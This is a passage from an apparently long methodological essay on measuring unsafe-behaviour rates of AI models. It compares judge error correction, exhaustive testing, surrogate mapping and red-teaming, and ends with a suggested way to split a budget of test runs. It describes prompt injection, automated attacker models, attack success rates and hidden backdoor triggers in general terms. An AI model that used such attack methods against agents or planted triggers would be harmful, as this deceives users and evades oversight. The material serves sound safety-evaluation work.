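The corrections so far use a single sensitivity r and a single false-positive rate f. Suppose two scaffolds both have a true unsafe rate of 0.1% and a judge sensitivity of 90%. The first produces short transcripts, on which the judge's false-positive rate is 0.1%. The second produces long ones, which raise that rate to 1%. The apparent unsafe rates are 0.19% and 1.09%, so the second scaffold looks almost six times as dangerous. Correcting both with the average false-positive rate of 0.55% gives a negative unsafe rate for the first and 0.6% for the second.

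A judge that catches a larger share of failures in one setting than in another can rank the two in the wrong order. If a chat setting has an unsafe rate of 0.5% and the judge catches 90% of failures, the apparent rate is 0.45%, ignoring false alarms. If an agent setting has an unsafe rate of 2% and the judge catches only 20%, the apparent rate is 0.4%, and the agent looks safer. Zhang and colleagues found that an automatic check was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depended on several turns, such as placing an order the customer had not confirmed. That difference could cause this kind of misranking. Their data come from one company's agent, but many dangerous actions by agents can also be recognized only from earlier steps.

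The same judge can also perform differently on different models. In the chatbot comparison by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate was 26% when the two models were Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 56% when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 human labels, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when the labelled runs and the test runs come from different distributions, but only if sensitivity (r) and the false-positive rate (f) are the same in both. A team can therefore measure sensitivity on a set with unusually many failures, but it cannot apply a false-positive rate measured on chat replies to long agent transcripts.

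Dobi and colleagues recommend drawing the human-labelled sample by the same method as the main one, so that the error rates apply to the same mix of cases. That corrects an overall average, but a map needs separate error rates for each group of settings. To label 3,000 safe runs for each of its 12 combinations of scaffold and tool access, the team would need 36,000 labels. Even if the judge made no mistakes on those runs, the team could conclude only that each false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Reading every flagged run avoids this labelling, because people remove the false alarms in each scaffold however common they are. The team still has to measure sensitivity separately, by inserting confirmed failures in each combination. At 30 per combination, that takes 360 examples, which should include failures that become visible only over several steps.

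## When is red-teaming a better use of the budget?

A team needs confirmed failures to test its judge, and these often come from *red-teaming*, which means deliberately searching for inputs or settings that make a model misbehave. The team could spend its whole budget on this search instead of estimating rates. It could also try to test every combination without using a surrogate model.

| Approach | What it can establish | What it can miss |
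|---|---|---|
| Testing every combination | Which settings on the list fail, if each gives the same result every time | Settings not on the list, and failures that occur only in some runs |
| Red-teaming | That a failure exists, with an example to study and fix | How often the failure occurs in use, and failures that nobody thought to look for |
| Mapping with a surrogate model | Rates for groups of settings and for average use | Isolated failures that the surrogate smooths over |

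### Testing every combination

Running each of the team's 12,000 settings once would take twice its budget, and the results would be conclusive only if every setting either always fails or never does. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% takes about 30 clean runs per setting, or 360,000 in total. Bertolino and Strigini observe in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove a program free of faults. When the output is random, even one run at every setting can't prove this, because a setting that passes once may fail on the next run.

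Software testers often compromise by using a covering array, which *TestifAI* (2026) describes as a minimal set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or any three. For the team's four factors (prompt, scaffold, tools and temperature), 1,000 runs can cover every pair of values, and 4,000 can cover every triple. If one prompt always fails in one scaffold, whatever the tools and temperature, the 1,000 runs will reveal it. If the failure needs one exact combination of all four factors, they have a 1 in 12 chance of revealing it. A covering array also provides no prediction for the combinations it leaves out.

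Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how much such shortcuts miss by running every test. They asked four models questions about images and altered the image (such as by blurring it), the wording of the question (such as by adding typos), or both. Each question had 40 tests with one alteration and 400 with two. A failure here is a wrong or badly formatted answer, not a dangerous act.

For the two Qwen models, questions that passed all 40 single tests failed fewer than 0.6% of their double tests overall, yet 26% to 29% of these questions failed at least one. Those that did failed fewer than ten of their 400 double tests on average. Even among questions that passed the 25 tests with both alterations at full strength, 11% to 14% failed at least one other test.

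Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 double tests. Covering arrays found 53% to 57% of the affected questions, starting with the strongest alterations found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail found about 80%. Running every combination once on models that are cheap to run can therefore help testers choose which combinations to try first on the next model. But these models gave short answers with greedy decoding, so a single run per test was nearly enough, whereas an agent would need many runs per test.

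### One bad setting in 12,000

Suppose the model always fails in one of the 12,000 settings and never fails in the others. If the team runs 6,000 different settings once each, chosen at random, it has a 50% chance of finding the bad one. If it draws the 6,000 without checking for repeats, the chance falls to 39%. If it runs 200 settings 30 times each, the chance is below 2%.

A surrogate model does not help, because every run before the discovery is safe and the results give no information about where the failure is. A smooth surrogate can make the search worse. When the bad setting's neighbours have all passed, a Gaussian process predicts a low rate there with little uncertainty, so an acquisition rule assigns the remaining runs elsewhere. Estimating the average would not reveal the problem either, since the true average is 1 in 12,000, or 0.008%, and 6,000 clean runs rule out only averages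 above about 0.05%.

Knowledge from outside the data does help. Suppose experienced red-teamers pick out 600 suspicious settings, perhaps those where the model is asked to tidy up files and has a tool that can delete them, and there is a 60% chance that the bad setting is among them. Testing those 600 first and 5,400 others at random raises the chance of finding it from 50% to 79%. If the 600 are no better than a random selection, the chance is still 50%, so the team loses nothing by testing them first, as long as it runs each setting at most once.

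Red-teamers can also follow clues. If a model partly complies, or considers the harmful act in its reasoning before rejecting it, they can adjust the request and try again. They can also write prompts that aren't on the original list. But if the failure is completely isolated and nobody has a good guess about where to look, searching for it is no better than picking prompts at random.

### A broad region with a 5% rate

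Suppose the model fails in 5% of runs when it uses one particular scaffold with full tool access, whatever the prompt and temperature. This region contains 1,000 of the 12,000 settings. If the team draws 6,000 runs at random, about 500 will be in the region, and about 25 of those will fail. Pooling the 500 runs gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 3.4% to 7.3%, even though the region averages half a run per setting. The surrogate only needs a separate rate for each combination of scaffold and tool access.

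A red-teamer who tried one of these settings would need 20 runs on average to see a failure, and that single transcript would not show whether the prompt, the temperature or the scaffold caused it. If the developer fixed the model's response to that prompt, the model would still fail in 5% of runs on the other prompts.

Software engineers debated this choice long before language models. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared "debug testing", which probes for defects, with "operational testing", which draws inputs as they will occur in use. They measured how reliable the program was after programmers had fixed every failure each method found. They found that either method can leave the program more reliable, depending on the case, and that the method that finds more failures can leave it less reliable than the other method would.

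For example, suppose a model has one fault that appears in 1 in 1,000 uses and another that appears in 1 in a million. With 3,000 random runs, the team has a 95% chance of seeing the common fault and almost no chance of seeing the rare one. Suppose a search always finds the rare fault but finds the common one only half the time. The search finds more faults on average, but after the team repairs the faults it finds, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 2,000 with the search and 1 in 20,000 with random runs.

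Frankl and colleagues measured a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, though they note that consequences can vary greatly. If the rare fault could cause a catastrophe and the common one produces rude replies, the search is the better choice. They also assume that a repair creates no new failures. That assumption is harder to defend for language models, because retraining one may change its behaviour in many settings at once.

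### Why a success rate is not a frequency

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which depends on how hard they tried, even though it looks like an unsafe rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% for one method of defeating a model's safety training and 31% for another. The 89% came from sampling 392 replies per request and judging the most promising one, while the 31% came from a single reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies will include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time, so the number of attempts alone could produce a gap this large.

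They then sent Llama 2 7B Chat the requests from a different study, without any attack. With 50 replies per request at temperature 2.0, 83% of the 160 requests got at least one reply that their judge counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had scored 88% on the same model. The judges differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using dating apps.

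Chouldechova and colleagues accept red-teaming as an "existence proof", which shows that a behaviour is possible and can reveal problems nobody had thought of. They object to treating the success rate as a measurement of safety without stating which requests, how many attempts and what kind of attacker it describes. Jones and colleagues point out that search in general can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place or stopping at a poor solution. Williams and colleagues found that prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them were a weaker guide to large changes in real use than replayed conversations were.

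### Attackers and hidden triggers

The average unsafe rate is much less informative when an attacker chooses the setting. Suppose an agent reads web pages, and one way of phrasing a hostile instruction works every time. Ordinary pages almost never contain that phrasing, so the rate is close to zero until somebody discovers it. After that, the rate depends on how often attackers use it. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads is called prompt injection, and most recent work on automated red-teaming concerns it.

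*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) treats resistance to prompt injection as a worst-case property, since a model is only as robust as it is against the most effective technique. The paper cites a test in which an attacker was allowed 150 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attacks in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood them in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently did not use it enough. Testing with a strong general search can therefore overestimate robustness.

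Hidden triggers, such as secret phrases, are as hard for a red-teamer to find as they are for multilevel splitting, because a near miss gives no feedback. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity might avoid the search, but researchers have tested it only on single tokens in small models.

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence that there is nothing to find, if the team knows how good its searchers are. Suppose the team puts the chance of a hidden trigger at 30%, and its red-teamers find 80% of the triggers that colleagues have planted in test copies of the model. If they find none in the real one, the chance falls to about 8%. If real triggers are harder to find than planted ones, the 80% is too high and the chance of a hidden trigger is more than 8%. Without a check like this, the team can't calculate how much a failed search should lower its estimate. *ASPIRE* (He,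 Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of automated red-teaming, does not treat failed attempts as proof of security.

### How much ground does automated red-teaming cover?

Automated red-teamers have become very good at finding failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. The model was tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest that were not part of its training, and it succeeded in substantially more of them than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

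On the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the figure partly measures how well the model learned to resist this one attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks written by people in the contest, which is encouraging.

The main weakness of such systems is repetition. Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to find new methods once one works. When Wallace and colleagues trained early versions of their attacker against a single defending model, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so they trained it against many different defenders.

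Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the process over three training runs. The share of harmful goals that the attacker achieved at its first attempt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, while its attacks on any one goal became 37–39% less varied, as measured by the distances between their embeddings. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the loss of variety was about 30%. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because Tava used only 26 goals and decided when to stop after seeing interim results.

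He and colleagues measured both success and variety. They counted each distinct combination of harmful outcome, method and location of the hostile text as one vulnerability.

| Search strategy | Successful tests | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Only refine known weaknesses | 45.5% | 24 |
| Only look for new ones | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that compared the first two strategies by success rate would choose the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

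One remedy is to work through a list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis have a language model write an attack for each of 132 variants of 34 known techniques, then rework any attacks that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90% of the techniques worked at least once, while no rival system got above 65%. The comparison favours their system, because the list used to score the systems is the same one it uses to search for attacks. No list can include techniques that nobody has described. They also tested one variant at a time, although real attacks typically combine several techniques.

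Another remedy is to repair the model during the search. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) periodically trained the target model to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarted the attacker so that it had to find different ones. They compared this with an earlier method that was already designed to produce varied attacks. When a model had been trained to refuse the earlier method's attacks, 31.28% of the attacks from *Active Attacks* still succeeded. When a model had been trained to refuse the attacks from *Active Attacks*, 0.07% of the earlier method's attacks succeeded. Repairing the model during the search added only 6% to the training time, though the models were small.

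Yun and colleagues found that embeddings can be a misleading measure of variety. The earlier method's prompts were far apart by that measure, yet many were requests for somebody's home address. Tava's figures also rely on embeddings, so they may not reflect the number of different strategies. A count of the techniques and settings tried, including those that failed, is more useful to a safety team than a single diversity score.

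### Using forecasts to direct a search

Estimates can help a team decide where to search. Jones and colleagues imagined a red-teamer with a fixed amount of computing power who wants to find the query with the highest unsafe rate. The red-teamer can have queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku or by a better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet needs 10 to 100 times as much computing power per query, so the red-teamer must choose between many ordinary queries and a few good ones.

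The red-teamer first gets between 100 and 1,000 queries from each model and measures each query's unsafe rate. The Gumbel-tail method then forecasts the highest rate that each model's queries would reach with the full budget, equivalent to 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku queries. In one example, Sonnet's queries were better and their highest rate rose faster with more queries, but the method correctly forecast that ten times as many Haiku queries would reach a higher rate.

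The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 such comparisons, a modest gain over the 54% from always picking the model that won more often. But a wrong choice matters little when the two models would do about equally well, and the forecasts were right 79% of the time when the models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. The experiment measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so it gives little evidence about whether the forecasts would help to choose between human red-teamers or between whole attack strategies.

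### Do rare-event methods need a search anyway?

Advocates of red-teaming can argue that estimating how often a rare failure occurs requires first finding examples of it. Importance sampling uses knowledge of what harmful outputs look like, as Jones and colleagues note, and multilevel splitting and surrogates also depend on finding some failures. The estimate fails if the search does, so the team might as well put its effort into searching.

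The premise is largely right, except for methods that extrapolate, such as the Gumbel-tail method, which can use token probabilities from queries that have never produced a visible failure. But the conclusion does not follow, because estimation methods such as importance sampling keep track of probabilities as they search. When importance sampling finds a harmful reply, the reply's weight shows how much it adds to the unsafe rate. An ordinary red-teamer who finds the same reply can't tell whether it would occur once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. The argument is a good reason to search first and then use the failures to build a proposal distribution.

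Mapping methods can also find failures when the failures resemble one another, as Huang and colleagues did by using a Gaussian process to choose questions. These methods do not work for a failure in an isolated setting, or for an attack that nobody has written yet.

The choice therefore depends mostly on who picks the setting. If only a company's own staff use a tool, and only on trusted files, the average and the broad regions matter most, so mapping should get most of the budget. If an agent reads email from strangers, somebody will look for the worst setting, so the team should try to find it first. Search should also get more of the budget when a single failure would be catastrophic.

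### Dividing 6,000 runs

Most teams need both, and software engineers have long considered mixtures, as in Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*. A reasonable starting point for the team would be this:

| Purpose | Runs | How the team chooses settings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the average | 1,500 | At random from the reference distribution |
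| Mapping | 3,000 | Spread over the 12 combinations of scaffold and tools, then by an acquisition rule |
| Search | 1,500 | By the red-teamers' judgement |

Dividing the budget limits both the mapping and the search. With 250 mapping runs per combination instead of 500, a combination with no observed failures could have an average failure rate of up to 1.2% instead of 0.6%. The 1,500 search runs would cover only ten scenarios at 150 attempts each, the number used in the Gemini test.

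The team must keep the search results out of the average. Suppose 15 of the 1,500 random runs fail, which is 1%, and 300 of the 1,500 search runs fail. Combining them gives 10.5%, which depends on how the team divided its runs between the two methods and is not an estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

Reweighting can correct this if the team chose the settings with known probabilities. For example, the team might suspect a group of settings that accounts for 10% of use and draw half of the search runs from that group at random. Each failure in the group counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each failure elsewhere as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With 60 failures in the group and one outside it, the estimate is (60 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/1,500, or 0.92%. Reweighting can't correct the results of a red-teamer who rewrites a prompt until it causes a failure, because nobody knows the probability of choosing that prompt,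 and it may not be in the reference distribution.

Search results can still improve the map. When a red-teamer finds a failure, the team should repeat it in fresh runs, in case the first failure was chance, and then try the same prompt in all 60 configurations. If the model fails in only one configuration, the team has found something like the isolated setting. If it fails in every configuration with full tool access, the team has found the edge of a region and can send mapping runs there. The team should give the surrogate the clean runs as well as the failures, or the surrogate will overestimate the rate.

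The team should red-team first and draw the random sample last, from the version it intends to release. If the developer repairs the model after red-teaming, any earlier random runs will have tested a different version. The team should also give the repaired model to a different red-teamer, because a model trained on one attacker's methods may resist that attacker and still fail against others.
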